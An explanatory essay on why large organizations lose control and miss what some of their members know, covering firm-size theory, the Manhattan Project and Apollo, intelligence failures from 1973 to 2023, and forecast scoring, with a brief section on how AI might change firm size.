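Williamson's model assumes control loss. In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, Calvo and Wellisz (1978) tried to derive control loss from employees' reasons to work or shirk. They found that the limit on firm size depends on whether employees know when someone is checking on them.

Suppose they do know, and work only while somebody watches. An owner who spends 40 hours a week watching ten supervisors, one at a time, gets four hours of work from each. The supervisors spend those hours watching 100 workers, also one at a time, so the workers put in 40 hours in total. The owner could have gotten as much work by watching a single worker herself.

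Unannounced checks work much better, because employees then have a reason to work all week. Suppose such checks get supervisors to work 90% of the time. Each can then check on nine people as often as a fully diligent supervisor could check on ten. If the firm gives each supervisor nine people, the next level will also work 90% of the time, and so will every level after it. The losses no longer multiply, so the firm can keep adding levels as long as a worker's output covers his wage and his share of the supervisors' pay.

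Yingyi Qian reached a similar conclusion in 1994 with a model in which managers both supervise and produce. According to Goubko and Mishin, pay and effort rise towards the top of Qian's hierarchy, and growth always adds to profit, though by less and less.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject Calvo and Wellisz's result and cite a mathematical refutation from 1981. Even if Calvo and Wellisz's result is right, it applies to laziness and not to misunderstanding. More frequent checks can make an idle worker busy, but they can't correct a worker who has misunderstood an order if the supervisor has misunderstood it too.

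### The time it takes to decide

In 1993 Roy Radner studied how long a hierarchy needs to combine information. Suppose headquarters wants the total of 1,000 sales figures, and a manager takes a minute to add each one. One manager needs 1,000 minutes. Ten managers can add 100 figures each and then combine their totals in pairs, which takes four more rounds of a minute each, for a total of 104 minutes. A hundred managers need 17 minutes, and 500 need 11. Hiring more than 500 doesn't help, because each round of combining has to wait for the one before it.

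If the firm has enough managers, doubling the number of figures adds only about a minute, so delay grows slowly with size, at least for work as easy to divide as addition. Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont argued in 1994 that people handle one kind of information faster when they specialize in it. This favours a larger staff, until reading one another's reports takes more time than specializing saves. *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* weighs delay against managers' wages and concludes that managers near the bottom should usually supervise more people than those near the top.

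These models help explain the shape of a hierarchy, but delay doesn't solve Williamson's puzzle. If two bakeries that each set their own prices every morning merged, they could still do so without waiting for headquarters.

### Why headquarters can't promise to stay out of the way

Williamson later answered that selective intervention fails because the people involved can't trust one another to stick to it. Klein (2010), in *Google Tries Selective Intervention?*, summarizes this as a commitment problem, in which senior managers can't credibly promise to intervene only when both they and junior managers would benefit.

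Suppose the bakery buys a mill and promises the miller all of the mill's future profits, so that he will work as hard as when he owned it. Since the machines no longer belong to him, he can increase his profits by skipping maintenance and running them until they break. The bakery can also cheat him, because it now sets the price it pays for flour and decides which costs to charge to the mill. Both can foresee this, so they will probably agree on a salary and regular inspections instead. That protects the machines and the miller but gives him less reason to cut costs or try new methods.

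Bonuses restore only part of that incentive. Williamson quotes a 1984 newspaper report that Eastman Kodak had paid employees $3.6 million in a year for their suggestions and estimated that these saved $16 million. The employees received less than a quarter of the savings, while an independent owner could have kept all of them until competitors caught up.

The Danish hearing aid maker Oticon had a similar difficulty in the 1990s. It let employees choose their projects, but managers could still overrule them. *More on Selective Intervention* cites its author's case study of the firm, which found that this selective intervention made the very flat organization hard to sustain. Some managers may also interfere because they enjoy power. In a model by Dessein and Holden (2021), firms with such managers have fewer levels and take on a narrower range of activities.

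This explanation meets Williamson's standard, since it identifies something that a merger makes worse. But it doesn't show why the damage would grow with the size of the firm. A company with 1,000 divisions might simply have the miller's problem 1,000 times. Growth would then stop only when the gain from adding one more division became smaller than the fixed damage it caused.

### What the people at the top don't know

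Subordinates may also distort reports deliberately. Gordon Tullock, an economist and former American diplomat, argued in 1965 that officials who want promotion tell their superiors what they want to hear. Another economist, Anthony Downs, proposed a "Law of Diminishing Control", which holds that the larger an organization becomes, the less control its leaders have over what it does (quoted by van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, via Williamson).

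Flattering reports all err in the same direction, so their errors accumulate, whereas copying errors may partly cancel out. During the Great Leap Forward, China's government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, and later reduced the figure to 200 million. Officials at five successive levels could have produced this error by each exaggerating by about 13%. The government took grain from villages on the basis of such reports, which contributed to a catastrophic famine. Downs noted that superiors can protect themselves by discounting reports they expect to be biased or by getting information from outside the hierarchy. But discounting works poorly if some subordinates exaggerate and others don't.

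Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that some knowledge never reaches the top even if everyone is honest. A shipping agent may know that a vessel will sail half empty next week. National statistics leave out facts like this, and the ship would have left before a central planner could collect them. Prices let people use such knowledge without reporting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers use less tin without needing to know why.

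Hayek was criticizing central planning of whole economies, but a large firm has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Klein prefers a related explanation for the limits of firms, from Hayek's mentor Ludwig von Mises. If one firm made everything, it would have no market prices for its steel or electricity, so it couldn't tell whether a product was worth more than the materials that went into it.

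Hayek's argument also implies that control loss isn't always harmful. If headquarters orders a mill to grind grain that the miller knows is too wet, the firm does better when he ignores the order. A firm can therefore answer questions that depend on local facts better than its leader could, provided she lets others answer them.

### What the sizes of real firms show

If bureaucracy badly hurt large firms, they should earn less than smaller ones, but advantages of size, such as cheaper supplies, can hide the damage. Canbäck (2002), in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, tried to separate the two effects using data on 784 large American manufacturers. Larger firms had more bureaucratic failures, which were associated with lower growth and profitability, while economies of scale worked in the opposite direction. The data covered one period, so the study can't rule out that poor performance makes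 a firm more bureaucratic.

Firms also don't cluster around one best size. Robert Axtell showed in 2001 that American firms with at least 1,000 employees were about one-eleventh as common as those with at least 100, and roughly the same ratio held for each further tenfold increase. Small differences in control loss could explain this wide range, since in the example above the best size was 25 times larger at 92% than at 90%. Luck could also explain it. Robert Gibrat pointed out in 1931 that if firms grow or shrink each year by random percentages that don't depend on their size, a few will eventually become enormous.

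Walmart, the largest private employer, has about 2.1 million employees, roughly 0.06% of the world's workers. So a firm can grow well beyond 15,625 people and still be tiny compared with Coase's one big firm.

The limit also seems to have risen over time. Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann reported in 2024 that the largest 1% of American corporations owned about 70% of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97% in the 2010s. But owning more assets doesn't mean doing more of the work in-house. Langlois notes that large firms such as Intel and Microsoft are far less vertically integrated than the older industrial giants, meaning they leave more stages of production to other companies.

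### Could AI raise the limit?

Coase noted in 1937 that the telephone could make firms larger by reducing the cost of organizing people at a distance, or smaller if it reduced the cost of using markets even more. Economists now make both arguments about AI.

Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argued in 2025 that AI could weaken Hayek's case for decentralization, because AI can record what only local workers used to know and process far more of that knowledge centrally. The same year, Peyman Shahidi and colleagues argued in a paper on the "Coasean singularity" that AI agents could greatly reduce the cost of finding suppliers, negotiating and writing contracts, which would give a bakery, for example, less reason to own a mill.

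Williamson's model suggests the first effect could be large. If AI tools let each manager supervise 25 people instead of five, orders would reach 15,625 workers in three steps instead of six, and 73% of the leader's intent would survive instead of 53%. This assumes that each step loses no more of that intent when managers give each person less attention. AI could also pass on the leader's exact words to everyone, although somebody would still have to work out what "cut costs" means for a particular bakery.

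Cheaper supervision would do less to solve the commitment problem. Better monitoring could stop the miller from ruining the machines, but headquarters could still change the price of flour. A boss who can see everything the miller does may also be more tempted to interfere.

Most of the firm-level evidence is about older kinds of AI. Tania Babina and her colleagues reported in 2024 that American firms that invested more in AI during the 2010s grew faster in sales and employment, and that the largest firms gained the most. But the growth came mainly from new products, so it is weak evidence on whether AI reduces control loss.

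## What do the Manhattan Project and Apollo show about organizational capability?

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which landed the first people on the Moon, are probably the strongest evidence that an organization can do what no individual could. Both also depended on a few crucial ideas, and historians have traced where those came from.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
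|---|---|---|
| Staff at the peak | about 125,000 | about 433,000 (all of NASA's work) |
| Cost at the time | about $2 billion | $25.8 billion |
| Duration | about three years, 1942–1945 | eight years to the first landing, 1961–1969 |
| Result | one test explosion and two bombs used against Japan | six landings by 1972 |

NASA's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* counts 390,000 people in industry, 33,000 at NASA's centres and 10,000 in universities. The cost comes from Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo*, whose total is within 1.6% of the figure reported to Congress.

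### Building every option at once

An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split when neutrons hit them, releasing more neutrons that split more atoms. In 1942 physicists knew of two candidates. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. Plutonium barely exists in nature, so the project would have to make it in nuclear reactors, which nobody had yet built.

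That October, the project's director, General Leslie Groves, asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the amount of material a bomb would need. They said within a factor of ten. Lenfle (2011) recounts in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* that Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to prepare for anywhere from ten to a thousand guests.

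Nobody knew which method would work, so Groves paid for several. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, one plant separated uranium with magnets and another pumped it as a gas through porous barriers. These two plants cost about half of the project's budget. Reactors at Hanford in Washington State made plutonium. The laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico worked on two main bomb designs. The gun design fires one piece of material into another, and the implosion design uses explosives to crush a ball of material from all sides.

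This money bought a better chance that at least one method would work in time. By the formula for disjunctive tasks, if each method has a one-in-three chance of working in time, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 33% with one method, 56% with two, 70% with three and 80% with four. Lenfle reports that economists at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, later concluded that the benefit of extra attempts falls rapidly after three or four.

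Even so, the project was in serious trouble by mid-1944. No method was enriching uranium well enough. The first plutonium from a reactor split spontaneously five times as often as earlier samples, so in a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece into another, the chain reaction would start before the pieces met and the bomb would fizzle. The gun design would therefore work only with uranium, and the project had no way to use the plutonium it was about to produce.

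The Manhattan Project ended up enriching uranium by combining methods. The physicist Philip Abelson had been developing another method, thermal diffusion, for the Navy, and the project had rejected it early on. In June 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested using it just for the first step. The new plant raised the share of uranium-235 only from about 0.7% to 0.9%, but its product then went to the gas plant and on to the magnets, which raised the share above 80%. Having several methods therefore did more than let the project pick the best one, because a method too weak to be chosen on its own made the others faster.

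### How Apollo divided the work

About 20,000 firms and universities worked on Apollo. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built one stage of the Saturn V rocket, and Grumman built the lunar lander. They could work separately because NASA fixed the interfaces between the parts in documents that specified each connection, down to the bolts, plugs and voltages. Neither side could change its half of a connection without the other's agreement.

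A mistake at one of these interfaces nearly killed the crew of Apollo 13 in 1970. The spacecraft's manufacturer had raised the voltage requirement for an oxygen tank's heater from 28 to 65 volts, but the tank's supplier never changed the heater's safety switches. NASA and both companies overlooked the mismatch for years. The switches failed during a procedure on the ground, the heater damaged the wiring, and the tank exploded on the way to the Moon.

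Testing caught many other mistakes. NASA fired complete rocket stages on test stands before flying them. The Soviet Union never did this with the 30-engine first stage of its Moon rocket, the N1, and all four launches failed between 1969 and 1972. The Soviet programme also had less money, so testing was not the only difference.

### The idea that a bomb was possible

The case for a practical bomb began with two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham. Most physicists thought a uranium bomb would have to be impossibly large, because they had natural uranium in mind. In 1939 Rudolf Peierls published a formula for the critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, but did not put numbers into it. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Otto Frisch asked him in early 1940 what would happen with a large sample of pure uranium-235.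 Using Peierls's formula, they calculated together that a bomb might need only about 600 grams.

The real figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) concludes that the estimate was far too low but the analysis was fundamentally sound. The error did little harm, since an aircraft could also carry 50 kilograms, and it may have helped by making the bomb look easier to build.

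The British government quickly set up a committee, which concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible. The American government was slower. Lyman Briggs, who chaired its uranium committee, locked the British reports in his safe, and the Birmingham physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly over that August to press the case in person. So the founding idea of the Manhattan Project came from two people outside it, and Briggs nearly let it go unused.

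### The turn to implosion

Richard Tolman raised the idea of implosion in 1942, and physicists discussed it, among other designs, at Berkeley that summer. At Los Alamos, Seth Neddermeyer argued for it in 1943 against colleagues who doubted that explosives could crush a ball evenly. Oppenheimer gave him a small group to work on it as a backup to the gun design.

When the plutonium gun failed, Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion in two weeks. By then the mathematician John von Neumann had shown that a faster, more violent implosion would work better. The British physicist James Tuck suggested shaping the explosives into lenses that would focus the blast inward, and the chemist George Kistiakowsky led the work on making the lenses. Robert Christy proposed a nearly solid plutonium core, which was easier to compress evenly. The laboratory settled the design in February 1945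 and tested it successfully in July, a year after the reorganization.

This is better evidence of depth than the founding memorandum is. No member of the laboratory seems to have had the knowledge to solve the whole problem, and no part of the solution would have worked alone. Oppenheimer had also funded a doubtful idea before he needed it. If he had dropped this backup in 1943 to save money, his staff would have had to start from almost nothing during a crisis.

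### John Houbolt's route to the Moon

When Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing in 1961, NASA had not decided how to get there. One option, direct ascent, was to use one enormous rocket to send a spacecraft straight to the Moon's surface and back. Another, Earth-orbit rendezvous, was to launch the parts of that spacecraft on two smaller rockets and have astronauts join them near Earth. A third, lunar-orbit rendezvous, was to keep the main spacecraft in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down and came back up.

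The third method saves weight because the heat shield and the fuel for the journey home never go down to the surface. If a rocket has to change its speed by v in total and its exhaust leaves at speed u, then

fuel needed per tonne carried = e^(v/u) − 1

A trip from lunar orbit to the surface and back requires a total velocity change (v) of about 3.8 kilometres per second, and the exhaust velocity (u) of Apollo's lander was about 3.05 kilometres per second. Each tonne carried down and back therefore needs about 2.5 tonnes of fuel, so leaving ten tonnes in orbit saves about 25 tonnes of fuel, before counting the savings in engines and tanks. But a separate lander needs its own cabin, guidance and power supply, which offset some of the saving.

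John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, campaigned for this method but didn't invent it. Hansen (1995) notes in *Enchanted Rendezvous* that Yuri Kondratyuk described it in Russia in 1916 and H. E. Ross in Britain in 1948. In 1960 William Michael of Langley worked out the advantage again. He first presented it one morning, and later that morning visitors from the aircraft maker Vought described a more complete version.

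Houbolt told NASA's leaders in December 1960 that lunar-orbit rendezvous would cut the weight they had to launch by a factor of 2 to 2.5. "His figures lie," replied Max Faget, one of the agency's leading spacecraft designers. Over the next year, five committees considered how to reach the Moon:

| Committee in 1961 | What it did with lunar-orbit rendezvous |
|---|---|
| Low | Left it out on the advice of one member |
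| Fleming | Avoided the question of rendezvous |
| Lundin | Ranked it third, with no first-place votes |
| Heaton | Refused to discuss it |
| Golovin | Compared it with the alternatives, then recommended a mixture of the two kinds of rendezvous |

In November 1961 Houbolt wrote a nine-page letter to Robert Seamans, NASA's second most senior official, bypassing several layers of management. Seamans passed it on, and a newly hired engineer, Joseph Shea, arranged more detailed studies. The spacecraft designers had meanwhile found that they couldn't give astronauts a good view of the ground from a craft large enough to make the whole trip, and in early 1962 they came to support Houbolt's plan. The rocket designer Wernher von Braun did too in June, although most of his own staff preferred Earth-orbit rendezvous, which would have needed more of their rockets. NASA announced its choice in July.

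People at NASA had serious reasons for doubt. Nobody had yet joined two spacecraft in orbit, and if the manoeuvre failed near the Moon, the astronauts could not get home. An organization this large will also nearly always contain somebody who turns out to be right. But Houbolt had calculations that others could check, and for much of 1961 he mainly asked them to do so. George Low later called his committee's decision a mistake and blamed himself for trusting one member instead of having the whole committee review Houbolt's work.

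Accounts still differ on how much Houbolt mattered. Robert Gilruth, who led the spacecraft designers, said they would have chosen the method without Houbolt. Low and Seamans remembered little sign of that before Houbolt's letter, and Low thought Apollo would probably have failed with any other method. Hansen largely sides with Houbolt. Either way, NASA took at least 18 months to accept a plan that one of its engineers had already explained to its leaders.

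The choice also made the work on Apollo easier to divide. A single spacecraft that had to land, take off and survive re-entry would have forced its designers into constant compromises. With two spacecraft, separate teams could design the lander and the command module for different jobs. Apollo 13's crew later used their lander as a lifeboat.

### How often large projects succeed

These two projects are famous because they worked, so they are weak evidence of how large projects usually turn out. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies project management at Oxford, has compiled a database of more than 16,000 large projects. In a summary for the Next Big Idea Club, he and the journalist Dan Gardner report that nearly 48% finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5%, or about 80 projects, also delivered the expected benefits.

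In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects and Why*, Flyvbjerg (2014) argues that the worst projects often get built instead of the best. Suppose two railways would each cost $2 billion, but the promoters of one claim it will cost $1.2 billion. A ministry that believes both estimates will choose the one with the lower estimate and go 67% over budget. Knowing about the problem doesn't necessarily prevent it. The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023) points out that Flyvbjerg's team helped assess the risks of HS2, a British railway whose estimated cost has doubled.

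Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui objected in 2018 that his work on transport projects measures cost overruns from the budget at the time of the decision to build. If the government later adds two stations, their cost counts as an overrun, although it paid for a larger railway. The projects also aren't a random sample, because researchers can include only those with usable records. Organizations that keep good records may also manage projects better, so the results could make projects in general look more successful than they are.

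The percentages are also a better measure of whether organizations keep their promises than of what they can do. An organization that promised a cure for cancer in 10 years and delivered it in 12 would count as a failure. The Manhattan Project had missed all its initial delivery schedules by the spring of 1944. A single Moon landing proves that an organization can reach the Moon. Flyvbjerg's data are much stronger evidence against the idea that a large staff and budget reliably produce good plans.

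### A state that couldn't see what farmers knew

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott argued that governments simplify the places they rule so that officials can count and control them, and that plans based on these simplified pictures can fail badly. One of his main examples is Tanzania, whose government moved at least five million people into planned villages between 1973 and 1976 to provide schools and clinics and to modernize farming.

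Officials often chose sites beside roads, where they could easily reach the villagers, without finding out enough about the soil and water. Farmers who knew which of their old fields flooded and which crops grew best in each one had to start again on unfamiliar land. Food production fell and the country had to import large amounts of grain, although drought was partly to blame.

Scott chose his cases because they failed, just as admirers of Apollo choose a success. He also didn't think all planning fails. In his account, the worst disasters require an authoritarian government and a population too weak to resist it. In Tanzania, people who knew a site was bad had little power to stop the move.

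The Manhattan Project was also secretive and centrally directed, but plutonium behaves the same way everywhere, so a small group at Los Alamos could measure it for the whole project. When the measurements contradicted the plan, Oppenheimer and Groves gave up the plutonium gun within about four months. The Tanzanian government could not have learned how to farm thousands of different places from any single measurement.

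### Throughput, depth and money

Both projects did far more work than any individual could. If NASA and its contractors employed an average of 250,000 people over Apollo's eight years, they did two million person-years of work, or 50,000 40-year careers. Even someone who understood every part of the spacecraft could not have designed and built more than a tiny fraction of it alone.

The evidence on depth is more mixed. Frisch and Peierls needed no large organization, and several people thought of lunar-orbit rendezvous independently. Implosion needed many specialists, but only a small part of the project. Los Alamos accounted for about 4% of the Manhattan Project's spending, while Oak Ridge, which mainly enriched uranium, accounted for 63%. Most of the money therefore went to carrying out ideas on an enormous scale, although building the Oak Ridge plants also required much original engineering.

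Neither money nor an idea alone explains the results. The United States spent about $3 billion on developing and building the B-29 bomber, more than it spent on the atomic bomb, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. Britain made important theoretical advances but couldn't afford a full bomb programme while fighting for its survival, according to Gosling's official history, *The Manhattan Project* (2010). Scientists in Berlin had discovered fission, but the German government never formed a coherent strategy for using it.

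Judged by its plans and not its resources, NASA did worse than Houbolt until it adopted his route to the Moon. The Manhattan Project did better by this measure, since nobody is known to have had a clearly better plan in 1942 than its plan to pay for several methods at once. By 1944 its staff had learned enough from those methods to combine them in a way that none of its leaders had foreseen.

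## Why do intelligence agencies miss what some of their own analysts see?

Intelligence agencies seldom get evidence as clear as the few measurements that convinced designers at Los Alamos that the plutonium gun wouldn't work. They have large staffs, secret information and strong reasons to be right, but they study governments and armed groups that hide their plans and change their minds. Analysts may wait years to learn whether they were right, and a correct warning can look wrong afterward. Oren (2023), in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War*, notes that if Israel had mobilized in time, Egypt could have called off its attack and mocked the Israelis for panicking.

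After a disaster, investigators often find that someone inside the agency had seen it coming. Whether this means the agency was less intelligent than its best analyst depends on why the others disagreed and how often that analyst had been wrong.

### The war of October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holiday of Yom Kippur. Most of Israel's soldiers were reservists, and the director of military intelligence, Eli Ze'ira, had promised enough warning to call them up. According to the official Agranat Commission (1974), he gave that warning at about 04:30 on the day of the attack. He expected war at 18:00, but it began at about 14:00.

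The commission put much of the blame on a theory that officers called "the conception". The theory held that Egypt wouldn't attack until it had enough air power to strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria wouldn't attack without Egypt. So analysts took an unprecedented build-up of Egyptian troops for an exercise. The idea had a good source. Brookings' *Enigma* recounts that it came from Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of Egypt's former president, who sold Israel secret Egyptian documents. But in 1972 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, decided to fight a limited war with the weapons he already had.

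Several people did expect war. According to Brookings, the head of the Jordan desk listened in on a secret meeting at which King Hussein of Jordan warned Israel's prime minister. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* mentions a lieutenant who twice reported Egypt's preparations. An intern at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, also dissented, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*.

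| Who saw the danger in 1973 | Where the warning stopped |
|---|---|
| Zussia Keniezer, head of Israel's Jordan desk | The head of research called him an "alarmist" |
| Benjamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in Israel's Southern Command | His superior disregarded it |
| Five of the six senior Israeli analysts who covered Egypt and Syria | Leaders saw only the department's official estimate |
| The NSA intern | The NSA had no authority to publish assessments, and the CIA was sceptical when she briefed it |

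On 5 October, Israel's military intelligence sent out a long list of Egyptian and Syrian preparations for war, but concluded in paragraph 40 of the same document that war was unlikely. No other Israeli body evaluated intelligence, so the cabinet had no second opinion.

Oren thinks the commission blamed the intelligence officers partly to spare the politicians. He says Israel's leaders suspected an attack about 36 hours beforehand but didn't call up the reserves because they believed the regular army could hold off an attack. The commission also found that the chief of staff should have recommended at least a partial mobilization on the information he had. A better estimate might therefore have helped less than the usual story suggests.

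### The estimate of Iraq's weapons in 2002

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons.

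The nuclear claim relied heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy tens of thousands of aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium. Centrifuge experts at the Department of Energy disagreed, because the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges but matched the ones Iraq used in artillery rockets. A small State Department bureau agreed with them about the tubes and also rejected the broader claim that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

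These objections got further than the ones in 1973, because they appeared in the classified estimate. But the majority view remained the main conclusion, and the public version left out many caveats and the names of the agencies that disagreed. Readers also had trouble telling which experts to believe, because the army's specialists in conventional weapons, who should have known most about rockets, wrongly said the tubes were unsuitable for them.

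Another dissent got no further than one manager. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came mainly from a defector code-named Curveball, who later admitted to lying. An American official who had met him raised doubts shortly before the secretary of state presented the claim to the United Nations. According to a 2004 Senate report, a CIA manager replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said.

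No agency was right about everything. The Department of Energy agreed, for other reasons, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and the State Department's intelligence bureau broadly accepted the claims about chemical and biological weapons. Anyone deciding which agency to trust would have needed to choose a different one for each question, and on some questions no agency was right.

### Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023

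Israel had a written version of the attack plan when the Palestinian group Hamas attacked from Gaza on 7 October 2023. According to the Israeli military's inquiries, summarized in JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures*, about 5,500 attackers crossed into Israel through 114 breaches in the border fence. They killed about 1,200 people.

Israel's domestic security agency, Shin Bet, learned of a Hamas invasion plan as early as 2018 but didn't consider it a realistic threat, according to the agency's own inquiry (Michigan Public, 2025). Military intelligence obtained a plan in 2022 and called it "Jericho Wall".

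A sergeant in the military's eavesdropping unit, known publicly as V, recognized this plan in Hamas's training exercises. In an email quoted by IDA, an American defence research institute, V told the Gaza Division's intelligence officer and other senior officers that Hamas forces had practised the plan and could carry it out. The New York Times reported in 2023 that a colonel in the division had praised a warning like this but thought the scenario was imaginary.

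The military's chief of staff didn't know that Jericho Wall existed, according to Zitun in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. The BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians* reports the military's finding that it failed to raise the alert level just before the attack partly because it wanted to protect valuable sources. News of unusual activity reached the offices of the prime minister and the defence minister overnight, but their military secretaries didn't wake them.

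The military and Shin Bet investigated themselves, so their reports are better evidence of what officers knew than of who was to blame. The reports also give little hope that reorganizing can prevent such failures. After 1973, Israel gave other agencies a larger role in analysis and set up a department, nicknamed the Devil's Advocate, to argue against military intelligence's own conclusions. Fifty years later, two agencies had seen Hamas's plans, and neither took them seriously enough. A second opinion adds little when both agencies start from the same assumption, in this case that Hamas was deterred and wanted to avoid a major war.

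### Noise, assumptions or decisions?

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) argued that the United States failed to foresee Japan's 1941 attack because it had too much irrelevant information, not too little relevant information. She called the clues that pointed to the attack "signals" and the irrelevant or misleading ones "noise". Signals and noise are easy to tell apart afterwards, but before the attack each signal also had an innocent explanation.

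Her account fits 1973 fairly well. *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Penney, 2012), a CIA historian's review, points out that Sadat had threatened war repeatedly over the previous two years and that his army had held similar exercises before. Her account fits 2023 less well, because V had already picked out the signal and explained what it meant. On Iraq, the agencies had too little reliable evidence and filled the gaps with what they already believed.

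The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that the analysts behind the Iraq estimate mostly made reasonable inferences from wrong assumptions. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, had hidden his programmes and was still obstructing inspectors, which seemed strange if he had nothing left to hide. Jervis thought that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain, but probably wouldn't have led them to conclude that Iraq had disarmed.

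Penney describes a similar mistake from 1973. American analysts knew of a detailed Syrian plan to attack with at least four divisions, but they doubted that Sadat or Syria's president would start a war he expected to lose. Sadat could lose on the battlefield and still gain if the war forced other countries to press for a settlement. The CIA itself had recognized this in May, when it estimated that if Egypt attacked, it would do so "in spite of the military consequences".

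Jervis's explanation also shows why the dissenters struggled to persuade anyone. In a hidden profile, members go wrong because they haven't pooled their facts, but Ze'ira had most of the facts in 1973 and interpreted them differently from the dissenters. He took further reports of Egyptian troops as more evidence of an exercise. Keniezer and the others could argue that he was wrong but couldn't prove it until the war began.

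In a 1978 article on why intelligence failures are inevitable, Richard Betts put more of the blame on the leaders who use intelligence than on the people who collect or analyse it. He also argued that every remedy has drawbacks. An agency that warns more readily will raise more false alarms, and leaders will start to ignore it. If an agency appoints someone to oppose every conclusion, colleagues may treat the objections as a formality. Israel's experience with its Devil's Advocate department is consistent with this, although we can't tell from one disaster how many smaller mistakes the department prevented.

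### How much does a correct dissenter prove?

Inquiries into a disaster look for people who predicted it and leave out those who predicted disasters that never happened. Books on the subject have the same weakness. In ISSF's *Roundtable 10-15*, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo wonders how far one such study can generalize, since all the wars it examines began with a successful surprise.

In the spring of 1973, Israel's chief of staff took the danger of an Egyptian attack seriously and put the army on an expensive alert. Eli Ze'ira, the head of military intelligence, said that war was unlikely, and he was right. That gave people a good reason to trust his judgment in September, but he turned out to be wrong when Egypt attacked in October.

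Suppose an attack comes in one month out of 100, and an analyst warns of 90% of attacks but also gives a false warning in 10% of peaceful months. Over 100 months, the analyst will average 0.9 correct warnings and 9.9 false ones, so 11 out of 12 warnings will be false. An agency that always predicts peace will be right in 99% of months, compared with 90% for the analyst.

A government may still be wise to act on the analyst's warnings. If it acts on every one, it will mobilize about 11 times in 100 months and reduce the expected number of surprise attacks from 1 to 0.1. If mobilizing completely prevents the damage from a surprise attack, this policy is worthwhile whenever that damage is more than about 12 times the cost of a mobilization. So the agency's forecasts can be more accurate than the analyst's and still lead to worse decisions.

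One correct prediction therefore doesn't show that an agency is less intelligent than its best analyst. The reasons the analyst gave at the time are better evidence. The Department of Energy's experts could point to the dimensions of the tubes, and V could compare Hamas's exercises with a written plan. On those questions, the agencies seem to have done worse than their best members.

### What happens when somebody keeps score

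Agencies could more easily tell which analysts to listen to if they scored their forecasts, but they seldom do. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government unit whose 15 analysts covered the Middle East and Africa. The analysts had assigned these forecasts numerical probabilities in internal drafts between 2005 and 2011.

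In 94% of cases, the analysts gave a probability above 50% to an event that happened or below 50% to one that didn't. The study also used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The analysts averaged 0.074. Somebody who knew only what percentage of the events happened, and gave that as every forecast, would have averaged 0.240.

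The analysts' main fault was too little confidence. When they gave a probability of 75%, for example, about 90% would have been more accurate. The famous failures would suggest the opposite, since in those cases agencies were far too sure of themselves.

Some of the questions were probably easy, such as whether either of two countries would start a war in the next six months, but the analysts also did well on the questions that experts rated as harder. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up by Mandel and Barnes with 3,622 forecasts, found no evidence that easy topics explained most of the analysts' success. Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts too vague to score, but including them with neutral values made little difference.

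An analyst can have a good average score despite a disastrous miss. If an analyst puts the chance of war in each six-month period at 10% for ten years, and war breaks out only in the last period, the analyst's average score is 0.05, which is better than the Canadian unit's.

Managers reviewed each Canadian forecast, and colleagues often commented on it, so Mandel and Barnes call the forecasts organizational products. They didn't compare the forecasts with what each analyst would have written alone. Their results therefore show that an agency can forecast well, but not whether it forecasts better than its best analyst.

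### Did volunteers beat the professionals?

The Good Judgment Project, a team of volunteer forecasters led by academics, won the American forecasting tournament of 2011–2015. People often claim that its best forecasters, called "superforecasters", were 30% more accurate using public information than intelligence analysts with access to secret information. If this is true, it is a serious problem for the agencies.

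*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* traces the claim to a study by Seth Goldstein and his colleagues and argues that people have misread it. The study compared the project's forecasts with those from a prediction market on a classified network, where American analysts traded. The project's best method of combining forecasts had an average error score of 0.15, 35% lower than the market's 0.23. But that method used a weighted combination of polls, while the analysts' forecasts came from a market that apparently had little trading. When the project's volunteers also used a market, they did about as well as the analysts.

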